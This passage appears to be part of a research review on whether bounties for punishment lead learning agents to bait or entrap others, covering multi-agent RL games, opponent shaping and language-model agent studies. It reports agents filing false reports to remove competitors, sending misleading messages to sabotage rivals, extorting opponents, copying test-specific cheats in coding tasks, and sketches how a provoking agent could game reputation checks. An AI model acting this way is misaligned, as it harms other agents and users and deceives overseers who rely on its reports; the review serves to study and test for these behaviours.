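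Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone does best if the group settles on one colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other, so they have to agree on which one and share the work.

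In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning, and eating can turn it grey. A grey agent has usually been living off other agents' work. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps removes it from the game for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

Vinitsky and colleagues measured the rise in the group's returns, excluding the internal reward, over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and ten of Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, one colour came to make up more than half of the berries on average. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers, because the method reinforces whatever pattern of punishment appears early on.

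The number of hits per episode stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the gain did not come from punishing less. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents used the beam differently. In Allelopathic Harvest, the internal reward increased the extra risk of being hit for agents that lived off others' work or planted a minority colour.

A rise in hits can't show that the agents in Clean Up were creating violators in order to punish them. Agents in both games also fire at rivals to keep them away from food, and the count includes those shots. In addition, an agent rewarded for punishing would be expected to punish more often even if it never influenced anyone's behaviour beforehand.

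### Freezing the standard

The method worked well only when Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifier from learning after 50 million training steps. When it kept learning in Clean Up, the group's return rose sharply early on and then quickly fell. They offer two possible reasons. Agents kept firing at cooperators by accident or while exploring, and the classifier may have learned from this to classify cooperation as punishable. Alternatively, the classifier may have forgotten how to recognise a bad behaviour once it had disappeared, so the behaviour could return unpunished.

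The first possibility resembles inventing a new offence, which is one of Landes and Posner's ways to enlarge the supply of offenders. It can happen without any agent intending it. Each mistaken shot adds a little evidence that its victim's behaviour is a violation, so later shots at agents doing the same thing can earn a reward. Freezing the classifier prevents this because the agents' shots can no longer change the standard. The agents can still change how often they punish and whether they comply.

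Other variations had less effect. A classifier trained only on the hits that each agent saw still improved the return, though by less than one trained on the public record. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the same value, slightly less than that of an apple, lowered the return a little, but it stayed above that of agents without the classifier.

An enforcer can still cause violations of a frozen standard. The enforcers in these games arguably had better bait than those in the berry game, because they could make food grow. Suppose the classifier labels grey agents as violators. If an enforcer plants berries or cleans up pollution near a target, the target has more to eat. When the target eats, it turns grey, and the enforcer can earn $\alpha$ by hitting it.

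Nobody observed agents laying bait deliberately, but it would be hard to recognise because planting and cleaning are the work that the group needs. An enforcer laying bait would look like a good cooperator that also punishes free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues measured returns, the mix of berries and pollution, and which colours were punished most often. To detect bait, they would have needed to know what an agent did before it punished and whether it had chosen where to work in order to punish others.

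Such bait may also gain the enforcer little. Agents in both games have to eat to score points, so grey agents appear whether or not anyone encourages them. In terms of the baiting condition, the chance of a violation is already high without bait, so bait can raise it by less.

### More violations and more punishment without provocation

A much older model shows most clearly why rising violations and rising punishment are not evidence of baiting. It builds on political scientist Robert Axelrod's norms game, in which a player can gain $T$ by breaking a rule, but doing so harms everyone else a little. Other players can punish the violation, but they lose some of their own score by doing so. A player's boldness is the probability that it breaks the rule, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation. Players with high scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation,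 and mutations occasionally change these two traits.

Axelrod found that the rule often collapsed. Vengeful players first drove boldness down, but punishing brought them no direct benefit, so vengefulness declined and boldness returned. As a remedy, Axelrod added a second rule, under which players also punish those who fail to punish. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) replaced this remedy with a bounty. Whenever a player breaks the rule, its neighbours share a fraction $f$ of the expected fine in proportion to their vengefulness.

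Sobkowicz simulated large networks, typically of 2,000 players. In the bounty version, each player had about five neighbours and received a share $f$ of the fine for each violator it punished. The fine was 20 points, and full vigilance cost 2. At $f = 0.01$, a player could earn at most 1 point from five violators, too little to cover the cost of watching them. At $f = 0.05$, it could earn up to 5. Sobkowicz also tested $f = 0.4$ and $f = 1$.

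With the smallest bounty, the results resembled those of a game in which players punish those who don't punish. With larger bounties, boldness and vengefulness rose together as $T$ increased relative to the fine. Sobkowicz concludes that players do best by being "a thief and policemen at the same time".

For example, suppose the bounty is 40%, breaking the rule gains 15 points, and every player has a vengefulness of 0.2 and breaks the rule whenever it can. With five neighbours watching, a violator is caught 67% of the time and loses 13.4 points on average, so it still gains 1.6 points overall. As an enforcer, the same player collects about 5.4 points from its five neighbours and spends 0.4 on vigilance. It does best by doing both, because breaking the rule does not reduce its bounties and punishing others does not raise its fines.

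Sobkowicz also ran a version that fixed each player's vengefulness at one minus its boldness, so players who often broke the rule rarely punished violations. Boldness still rose with the gain from breaking the rule in much the same way. The violations therefore did not depend on players combining rule-breaking with punishing.

They could not have depended on provocation either, because a player in this model has no action that affects whether its neighbours break the rule. Each neighbour's boldness changes only through reproduction and mutation, so $q_1$ always equals $q_0$ in the notation of the baiting condition. Violations and paid punishment still increased together, because a larger gain made rule-breaking more attractive and more rule-breakers made enforcement more profitable.

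## How a learning agent could discover baiting, and how to test for it

Bait would have been hard to lay in the berry game, and nobody looked for it in the other experiments. An agent able to lay bait could still discover baiting by trial and error, without working out that bait causes violations. It would only have to lay bait by chance often enough for the bounties that followed to change its policy.

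### From bait to bounty

Credit assignment is the problem of linking a reward to the earlier actions that produced it. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

Suppose an enforcer happens to lay bait at a cost of 2 points. The target breaks the rule, and 50 steps after the bait the enforcer punishes it and collects 15 points, which discounting at 0.99 reduces to about 9.1. A common learning method gives the bait a credit equal to the discounted rewards that followed it, minus the return $v(s_0)$ that the network had predicted for that situation:

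$$\text{credit} = \left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right) - v(s_0).$$

Training makes the action slightly more likely in similar situations if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the earlier worked example, an enforcer that lays no bait makes a catch in 4% of encounters, so the network predicts about 0.4 points. Bait leads to a catch in 28% of attempts, and the bait then earns a credit of 9.1 − 2 − 0.4, or 6.7 points. In the other 72%, the credit is about −2.4. The average credit is 0.18 points, so over many attempts the enforcer baits more often.

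The enforcer can make this calculation without intending to entrap anyone, and without knowing what the target wants or why it broke the rule. To the learning algorithm, the target is part of the environment, like a bush that sometimes yields 15 points and does so more often after certain actions.

The enforcer also turned, waited and walked during those 50 steps, and these actions receive credit along with the bait because they too came before the bounty. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this problem with a small maze in which only the first choice affects whether the agent reaches the reward, although the agent goes on choosing afterwards. They warn that when feedback is delayed and noisy, lucky outcomes are hard to tell from those the agent caused. Over many repetitions, the credit for a left turn that makes no difference eventually averages out to about zero, because the turn comes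 before successes and failures alike, whereas baiting raises the average reward.

Credit for a bounty can also reach earlier actions in shorter steps, through the network's predictions. After enough catches, the network predicts a higher return whenever a target stands among taboo berries, because bounties often follow. When an enforcer then removes the last harmless berry, its predicted return rises immediately, from about 0.4 points to 2.5. Many algorithms learn from such changes in prediction, so they can reinforce baiting before the target has eaten anything.

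### What slows discovery

A longer delay between bait and bounty makes the gain from baiting smaller and harder to distinguish from luck. In the example, where the bounty comes after 50 steps, the enforcer would need about 2,500 encounters with bait and as many without before the average gain was twice its random error. If the bounty came after ten steps, about 110 of each would be enough. Both figures ignore the other rewards the enforcer collects in the meantime, which add noise.

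Agents that train for tens of millions of steps can reach these numbers, provided they try the bait at all. An agent that chooses at random among eight actions performs a particular sequence of five about once in 33,000 attempts. Bait that takes a single action is much easier to find. Bait that brings its own reward, such as eating the harmless berries near a target, is also much easier to find, because the agent has a reason to try it before it ever earns a bounty that way.

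Targets may also learn to comply before enforcers learn to bait. Early in training, when an enforcer might catch only two violators in ten, bait in the worked example earns it 0.9 points and loses it 2. Later it catches eight in ten, but by then experienced targets may resist. If bait raises the chance of a violation by only 10 percentage points, it earns 1.2 points, which is still less than 2. Baiting increases the enforcer's total reward only between these two stages, so the enforcer has to discover it then. In the berry game, targets learned to comply soon after enforcers learned to punish, so this period may have been short. New targets that have never met an enforcer would make baiting worthwhile again.

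### Changing the surroundings and provoking the target

How easily an enforcer discovers baiting also depends on whether it can change the target's surroundings, act on the target directly, or affect what the target learns.

An enforcer can change a target's surroundings by removing permitted options or adding forbidden ones. In Allelopathic Harvest, the planting game of Vinitsky and colleagues, agents can use one beam to change a berry's colour and another to punish other agents. If the designer made one colour taboo, an enforcer could turn the safe berry in front of a target into a forbidden one in a single action.

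Removing an option has little effect if the target can find it elsewhere. *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how one agent can manipulate others in simulated robot tasks. In one task, some robots have to pull a lever so that others can leave through a door. When one robot refused to move, nobody escaped from a group of two that needed one robot at the lever, or from a group of four that needed three. A group of four that needed only two escaped without its help. Similarly, an enforcer that tries to leave a target with only forbidden options may fail because other agents or other patches of food still provide permitted ones.

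The enforcer can also attack the target to make it retaliate, if retaliation breaks the rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an enforcer can defect to make its partner defect in return. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. With the usual payoffs, the enforcer loses 2 points each time it provokes the partner this way, so it comes out ahead if the net bounty is more than 2 points and nobody punishes the enforcer's own defection.

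An enforcer would probably discover this kind of provocation more easily than any other. It takes one action, and the violation follows in the next round, so discounting barely reduces the bounty. The target's habit of retaliating, which helps keep cooperation stable, also makes its violations predictable.

Li and colleagues tested their attack on agents called Reciprocators, whose training encourages them to treat each other as they are treated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with two, three or four players, the Reciprocators' success rate fell from close to 90% to below 10%. The same attack barely changed the results in that game for agents trained with another method. The experiment shows that reciprocating agents can be vulnerable, but the attacker did not have to discover this for itself. Li and colleagues wrote the manipulation into its objective, which rewards it for outscoring the others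 and for raising or lowering the group's total.

### Shaping what the target learns

The third kind of influence acts on the target's learning. Most agents in the experiments so far are naive learners, meaning that each treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent anticipates how its actions will change what another agent learns, and chooses actions that teach the other agent something useful to the shaping agent.

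The method began with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which is usually shortened to LOLA. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the settings of two agents' networks, and $V^1$ the first agent's expected return. A naive learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. A LOLA agent looks one step ahead, to the return it will get after its opponent's next update, $\Delta\theta^2$:

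$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

The last term measures how much the opponent's update will help or hurt the first agent. Because the opponent learns from how the first agent treats it, the first agent can adjust its behaviour to make that update more helpful. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners usually ended up defecting, whereas two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated.

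LOLA looks only one update ahead and requires an assumption about how its opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method without either restriction. M-FOS treats each game as a single move in a longer game, during which the opponent updates its policy 100 times. It learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the highest total return over the longer game.

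In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used to test M-FOS, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the opponent cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a milder form of exploitation. The opponent did worse than it would have by always defecting, because it could not find its best response in a single update. This supports the earlier calculation that an enforcer gains most from targets that learn slowly.

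M-FOS could see its opponent's policy in that game, but not in a second one, where players collect coins and can take each other's. There it averaged 44.26 and the naive learner −24.62, which suggests that only the naive learner was cooperating. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which discusses M-FOS as a security case study, nevertheless describes the naive learner as guided toward "socially optimal cooperation".

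Two recent studies examine shaping in agents closer to those that companies now deploy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small language models to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One model updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had updated five times, and it received a running count of past outcomes. The shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1 each. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not by itself produce this advantage. The study used one model with about two billion parameters, and the players chose from fixed moves instead of talking to each other.

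The other study needed no special shaping method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues first trained an agent against many different opponents, until it could work out an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then froze that agent's network and used reinforcement learning to train a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first one, pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

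Weis and colleagues' result removes an obstacle to shaping under bounties. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.004% of its value, so an ordinary enforcer gets almost no credit for what a target learns between long episodes. If the target adapts within an episode, as language models can, the enforcer benefits soon enough for ordinary training to reinforce the shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a newer method that works beyond two-player games, with several agents that each have only a partial view of the environment.

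None of these shapers earned a bounty, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they steered their opponents towards cooperation because cooperators are profitable to exploit. An enforcer paid for each violation it punishes would instead profit from steering its target towards violations. It might leave early violations unpunished until the target had learned that breaking the rule is rewarding, and then start punishing them to collect the bounty. Garcia Segura and colleagues provide some evidence that the direction of shaping depends on the shaper's payoffs. When they changed only the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff, the shaper stopped exploiting its opponent and both players cooperated. A bounty for punishing defection would also change the shaper's rewards, but nobody has tried it.

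### Paying another agent to do something costly

Some agents can influence what others learn by giving them rewards. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents that could send each other part of their reward. They played the lever-and-door game, with the prize for leaving reduced to 1.1 points. One agent rewarded the other for pulling the lever, then later stopped. The other continued to pull it at a loss, while the first kept the whole prize. This exploitation came from an agent maximising its own reward, and nobody had programmed it.

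An enforcer could bait a target by giving it a few points to break a rule, collecting a larger bounty for punishing it, and ending the gifts once the target had formed the habit. The enforcer would then collect bounties on any violations the habit still caused, without giving away more points. But the habit would probably fade faster in the berry game, where the target loses 35 points with each punishment, than it did in Chelărescu's game, where each trip to the lever took away 1 point.

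Li and colleagues tried a cruder method, in which an attacker sent other agents a fake reward of 50 points whatever they did, while the game's own rewards were at most 10. Because every action seemed equally good, the agents had little to learn from, and almost none of them completed the task. To bait a target, the enforcer would instead have to make the reward depend on the target taking the forbidden action.

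Chelărescu also measured exploitation as the return an agent earns when all agents learn independently minus the return it earns when they can pay one another. A positive difference means accepting payments left the agent worse off. Adding an action that let agents refuse payments removed the exploitation, but the agents also stopped cooperating.

### A test that separates baiting from better detection

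No published experiment appears to have tested whether a bounty leads trained enforcers to cause violations. Ye and Steinhardt come close in one respect, since they record each agent's violations and its true and false reports. Those records don't show whether the reporter caused the violation.

A test could start by training the targets with a scripted enforcer until they know the rule but still break it occasionally. The experimenter then freezes their networks so that every enforcer meets the same targets, and trains four groups of enforcers. Two groups earn a bounty for each verified violation they punish, and two don't. Only one group in each pair can influence the targets. To block influence by the other two groups, the software could replace every berry an enforcer eats, hide the enforcer from the targets, and make its beam harmless to agents that haven't broken a rule.

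After training, the experimenter saves the complete state of the game at many moments, including the targets' memories, and runs the game twice from each saved state, once with the trained enforcer and once with a passive one that stands still and never fires. Each run ends when a target first breaks the rule, or after a fixed number of steps. The share of runs with a violation gives $q_1$ for the trained enforcer and $q_0$, the counterfactual violation rate, for the passive one. These are the two quantities in the baiting condition.

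Stopping at the first violation keeps later punishments from affecting the comparison. Otherwise, the trained enforcer might deter a second and third violation while the passive one deterred none, which could hide the baiting. Attacks before the first violation still count.

The saved states must also come from before the enforcer lays any bait. If it has already cleared the harmless berries, the target may eat a taboo one even after a passive enforcer takes over, and the two runs will look the same. Taking the states from games with a passive enforcer avoids this problem.

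The table gives invented results for the case where targets near a passive enforcer break the rule in 5 of every 100 runs. Each entry is the number of runs with a violation when the trained enforcer is present.

| Group of enforcers | If the bounty causes entrapment | If it only improves detection | If enforcers bait by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, can influence targets | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| No bounty, can influence targets | 5 | 5 | 12 |
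| Bounty, cannot influence targets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No bounty, cannot influence targets | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Entrapment would produce extra violations only where enforcers have both a reason to cause them and a way to do it. If the bounty only improved detection, enforcers would catch a larger share of violators, but targets would violate no more often than they do near a passive enforcer. The last column covers enforcers that clear away harmless berries because they are hungry, and so cause violations for a reason other than the bounty. Extra violations among targets that the enforcer supposedly can't influence would mean that the experimenter had missed a way to influence them.

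A trained enforcer might also frighten targets into complying while it baits them. The two effects could cancel out, so finding no difference in total violations would not rule out baiting. It would help to compare the runs separately for situations such as when the enforcer is close to the target and when it is out of sight.

Detecting a small effect takes many runs, but not an impractical number. To detect a rise from 5% to 7% reliably, the experimenter would need roughly 2,200 saved states for each kind of enforcer. Training many separate populations matters more, because one population may discover a form of bait that the others never try.

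Changing the discount factor would provide a further check. If the bounty arrives 50 steps after the bait, baiting in the worked example yields a net gain at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.98. Enforcers trained with the lower value should therefore bait less, even though the bounty is the same. The experimenter could also remove the bounty and continue training. Baiting should then gradually disappear if it loses points overall, but remain if other rewards make up for the loss.

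### Testing for influence on learning

A test with frozen targets can't detect an enforcer that baits them by changing what they learn. To detect one, the experimenter has to copy the targets partway through training and let both copies keep learning, one with the bounty-seeking enforcer and the other with a scripted one. Both copies then face the same new enforcer. If the copy that trained with the bounty-seeking enforcer breaks the rule more often, that enforcer taught it to break the rule.

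The scripted enforcer used for comparison should punish the same proportion of violations as the trained one. If it punished none, targets would violate more for that reason alone, which could conceal the effect of the trained enforcer. But matching the proportion would miss an enforcer that encourages violations by leaving some unpunished, since the scripted enforcer would leave the same proportion unpunished. Detecting this requires a second comparison, with an enforcer that punishes every violation it can reach.

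## Language-model agents that report one another

An enforcer that learns by trial and error has to lay bait by chance before it can learn that baiting earns a reward. A language-model agent could skip that step, because it can read the rules and work out what it would gain if a rival broke them. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, reporting a rival earns no bounty, but it benefits the reporter indirectly, because a removed rival no longer competes.

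### What a reporter gains from a removal

Ye and Steinhardt built three environments, each with its own written rules, and ran each for 15 rounds. In the first, 16 to 64 agents write advertisements for different products. Each round, 64 simulated users vote for the one they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. In the second, agents run rival chatbots. The software pairs the agents at random and gives each pair the same request. Five simulated users vote on the two answers, and the agent with more votes earns one point. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a shared lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and each may take up to 100 a round.

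The gain from removing a rival differs greatly between these games. If every user votes, removing one of 16 advertisers raises the average agent's votes per round from 4 to about 4.3, while removing one of 64 raises them from 1 to about 1.02. Every survivor shares the increase, whether or not it filed the report. Among the chatbots, removing an average rival wins no extra points, because the software pairs the survivors with one another.

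The lake's stock grows by at most 225 fish a round, so 16 agents can take about 14 each without shrinking it. An agent that takes 100 uses up seven agents' shares, so removing it saves far more fish than removing a careful one.

### False reports

To isolate the effect of the bad advice and insecure code, Ye and Steinhardt gave the other half of the agents the same amount of fine-tuning on good advice and secure code. The many false reports in the advertising and chatbot games came from the half trained on bad advice and insecure code. Some of these agents gave their motive in their written reasoning, including one that reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

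In the lake setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain that advertisers and chatbots lose users to any rival, honest or not, whereas agents in the lake lose fish to the rule-breakers. They conclude that the agents used reports strategically.

However, the agents seem to have responded to the kind of game they were in without calculating how much a report would earn them. Going from 16 advertisers to 64 makes the gain from a removal about 17 times smaller, yet the rate of false reports hardly changed. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that current models may lack the sophistication to adjust. Agents that were simply told to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the lake that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

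A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern of false reports. False reports also became more frequent as Ye and Steinhardt increased the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. This is worrying for bounties because nobody trained these agents to misuse reports.

### Checking reports and rating reporters

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. Under the first, called Naive, any report removes its target. Under Checked, a small language model first reads the rules, the reporter's stated reason and the target's actions over the last three rounds, and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. An agent that files a false report faces no penalty under Checked and can try again next round, whereas Backfire removes any agent whose report fails the check.

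RepVote keeps every reporter in the game but gives each one a reputation,

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f},$$

where $v$ is the number of its reports that passed the check and $f$ the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. When it reports a target, its reputation counts towards the target's suspicion score, and the check takes place once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a worse record needs others to report the same target.

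The weakness of RepVote is that an agent can hide false reports among valid ones. As long as fewer than one report in three is false, its reputation stays above 2/3 in the long run. EscRepVote makes each false report count for more than the last:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k\,\dfrac{f(f+1)}{2}}.$$

With $k = 3$, the value used in the main experiments, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. An agent that files 300 reports can stay at 2/3 or above with up to 100 false ones under RepVote, but with only up to nine under EscRepVote.

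The table gives the results for the fine-tuned agents. The score measures how much better than chance each mechanism was at removing rule-breakers rather than rule-abiding agents, with 1 meaning no better.

| Mechanism | Cost of a false report to the reporter | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | None | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | None | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | Removal | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
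| RepVote | Some reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | More reputation each time | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots. It treats an honest mistake like a deliberate lie, and when the checking model wrongly rejects a true report, Backfire removes the agent that filed it. But when Ye and Steinhardt explicitly told the bad agents to use reports as a weapon, Backfire scored 6.83 among the chatbots and EscRepVote only 1.83. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, which makes it the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agent to expect.

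### What a record of valid reports leaves out

All of these improvements target framing. A provoked violation is real, so a report of it passes the check and raises the reporter's reputation.

Suppose an enforcer provokes ten violations under EscRepVote and reports each one. Its reputation is 12/13, or about 0.92. An honest agent that files ten valid reports and makes one mistake has a reputation of 12/16, or 0.75. The formula therefore gives the enforcer a higher reputation than the honest agent. This is an inference from the formula, since Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that provoke violations.

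The difference has no practical effect at first, because both agents are above 2/3 and either can trigger a check alone. After a second mistake, the honest agent drops to 12/22, or about 0.55, and needs another agent's support to get a report checked, while the agent that provoked its ten violations can still trigger a check alone.

Provoked violations would also let an enforcer offset the false reports it makes to frame other agents. To stay at 2/3 under EscRepVote, it needs six valid reports to offset one false one, 18 for two and 36 for three. An agent that can bait its rivals can produce those violations instead of waiting for them to occur. Removal limits this, because a removed target can't break the rules again. Ten provoked violations require ten different targets, most of the population in a game with 16 agents.

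Checking reports also makes provocation relatively more attractive, as it does with a bounty, because no one can get a rule-abiding rival removed until it breaks a rule. The checking model is unlikely to identify who caused the violation, because it receives the target's actions and is instructed to judge "without making assumptions about the broader context". A private message from the enforcer inviting the target to break the rule would not be among those actions.

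Ye and Steinhardt suggest, as future work, giving small bonuses for reports that prove accurate, so that agents report more of what they see. They warn that each such addition "introduces its own attack surface". Under the payoffs above, removing an average chatbot earns the reporter no extra points, so the reporter has little reason to provoke it. With a bonus, the reporter would gain from reporting any rival it could lead into a violation.

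### Messages that resemble bait

The agents could also send each other private messages, and a few of the badly trained ones used them in ways that come close to provocation. In the chatbot game, some sent their opponent misleading instructions to make it give a weaker answer or break the rules. One told its opponent to say that the United States should admit no more immigrants. Another wrote in its reasoning that it hoped for a negative response "that the user might not like".

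These agents were trying to win the vote, and none of the published examples shows the sender reporting its opponent afterwards. The game would have made that difficult because agents write their answers at the same time, and the software delivers messages only once all the answers are in. A message meant to spoil an answer arrives too late to do so and may affect only the answer to the next request, by which time the software has drawn new pairs. With 16 agents, the sender has one chance in 15 of meeting the same opponent again and seeing what it wrote.

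The lake offers a better opportunity for entrapment. Some agents there invited others to break the rules by secretly overfishing together, and every agent sees what the others caught in the previous round. An agent could make the proposal, take a modest catch itself and report whoever accepted. Ye and Steinhardt do not say whether any agent did this, and they describe hostile messages of all kinds as rare. Someone could check for it in their records of messages, catches and reports.

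### Leading another agent to cheat

Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents to test whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade code that singled out particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Some agents could also read a file showing their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

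In one experiment, Vaid measured both quantities in the baiting condition, the chance of a violation without bait ($q_0$) and with it ($q_1$), by comparing agents whose file contained no accepted cheat with agents whose file contained one. Cheating rose from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. A single visible cheat thus raised the chance of a violation by 41 to 77 percentage points, compared with 30 for the bait in the worked example from the berry game.

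But models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and when it could see one that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An enforcer that wanted to exploit this would have to get a cheat into the file, and it could be reported if it submitted one itself. Showing the cheating code as an anonymous snippet avoids that risk but has less effect, raising cheating among agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Teammates cheated no more often when the cheating agent also recommended its method in the team chat (53 of 84) than when it stayed silent (54 of 84). A warning from an honest agent cut the number who cheated to 18.

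Punishing a cheat in public did little to stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. An enforcer paid for each violation could therefore gain by leaving punished violations where other agents can see them. But the copying agents in these experiments risked no penalty, and might have been more careful if they had.

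A single piece of bait can also reach several targets. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. If an enforcer loses 2 points by planting bait that six neighbours see, it loses only a third of a point per target. But the planted agents can't have caused all of that cheating, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, agents also cheated more after merely seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test. Every network contained a planted cheater, so there is no network without one to compare them with.

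A message from a teammate can be enough to change how some models behave. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave them similar impossible tasks. A scripted fourth member either said nothing, said that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", or said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. The researchers chose the message at random, so any difference between the groups comes from what the fourth member said.

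Among agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% cheated when the fourth member was silent and 98% when it admitted to cheating. An enforcer paid for each violation would collect 98 payments for every 100 agents that received the admission, though the message would have caused only 20 of those violations. The honest message lowered cheating to 45%. Across all seven models, the admission raised cheating only from 63% to 66%, mainly because several models either always cheated or never did, whatever the message.

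In the same study, the two Claude models never cheated, and in 87% to 97% of their final reports they told the user what the fourth member had done. Agents running the other five models mentioned it at most 20% of the time. Ozer and colleagues also told half the teams that a human auditor would read the chat, but this did not reliably increase reporting.

In this study, the models that reported cheating most often were ones that refused to cheat, even when invited. An enforcer that entraps others must be willing to both encourage a violation and report it. Ozer and colleagues scripted the encouragement, and neither they nor Vaid paid any agent when another broke a rule. Their results show that some language models can be led into violations, but whether a language model would lead others into them to collect a bounty is untested.

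### Whom language models punish

Punishment games show how these models behave when they earn nothing by punishing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, groups of seven agents could spend tokens to reward or fine one another. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. The language models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, all rewarded more often than they punished, with between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward. Such models would probably not punish violations readily without a bounty.

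By contrast, in a later study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), punishment did not reliably make agents more cooperative, although they bought it in a median of 97% of runs. Final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, and they fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

One possible reason is that the agents punish the wrong targets. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In three of the middle sizes, agents that contributed more to the group received more punishment. The largest model punished low contributors instead. The pattern shifted with the wording of the instructions, and Teo treats it as a secondary result that needs replication. A bounty paid only for verified violations would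 at least not reward agents for punishing generous contributors.

Teo also measured two responses that an enforcer might exploit. The agents hardly retaliated, since being punished in one round barely affected whether they punished anyone in the next. But the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens less for each token that the other three players' stated average contribution fell. If one of those three cut its contribution from 20 tokens to nothing, the average would fall by 6.7 and the model would give about three to five tokens less. An enforcer could cut its own contribution and then punish the model for giving too little. This might not work for long in a real game, because over ten rounds the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, whatever the others did.

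### Baiting scammers on purpose

Some designers want their agents to bait. In scambaiting, an agent poses as a victim and keeps a scammer talking until the scammer names a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet to send money to. The defender can then report the account and have it closed. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, model this as a game in which the scammer doesn't know whether the other party is a victim or a baiting agent.

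The conversation moves in stages from building trust to asking for money to disclosing the account. The scammer updates its belief about whether the victim is real after each exchange, and goes further only while it believes so. It loses a payment if it gives up on a real victim too early, and an account if it mistakes a baiting agent for a victim. In simulations, scamming stopped being profitable once baiting agents made up a large enough share of the apparent victims. When both sides improved at the same pace, the defenders usually had the advantage, because imitating victims better helped them more than detecting bait better helped the scammers.

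Unlike an agent that has been talked into cheating, a scammer is already committing the offence when the baiting starts. Satyam and colleagues consider only what happens after first contact, when the scammer is already looking for someone to defraud. The agent draws out account details that the scammer would probably otherwise have given to a real victim. In terms of the baiting condition, $q_1$ is close to $q_0$, and the agent mainly changes who receives the request for money.

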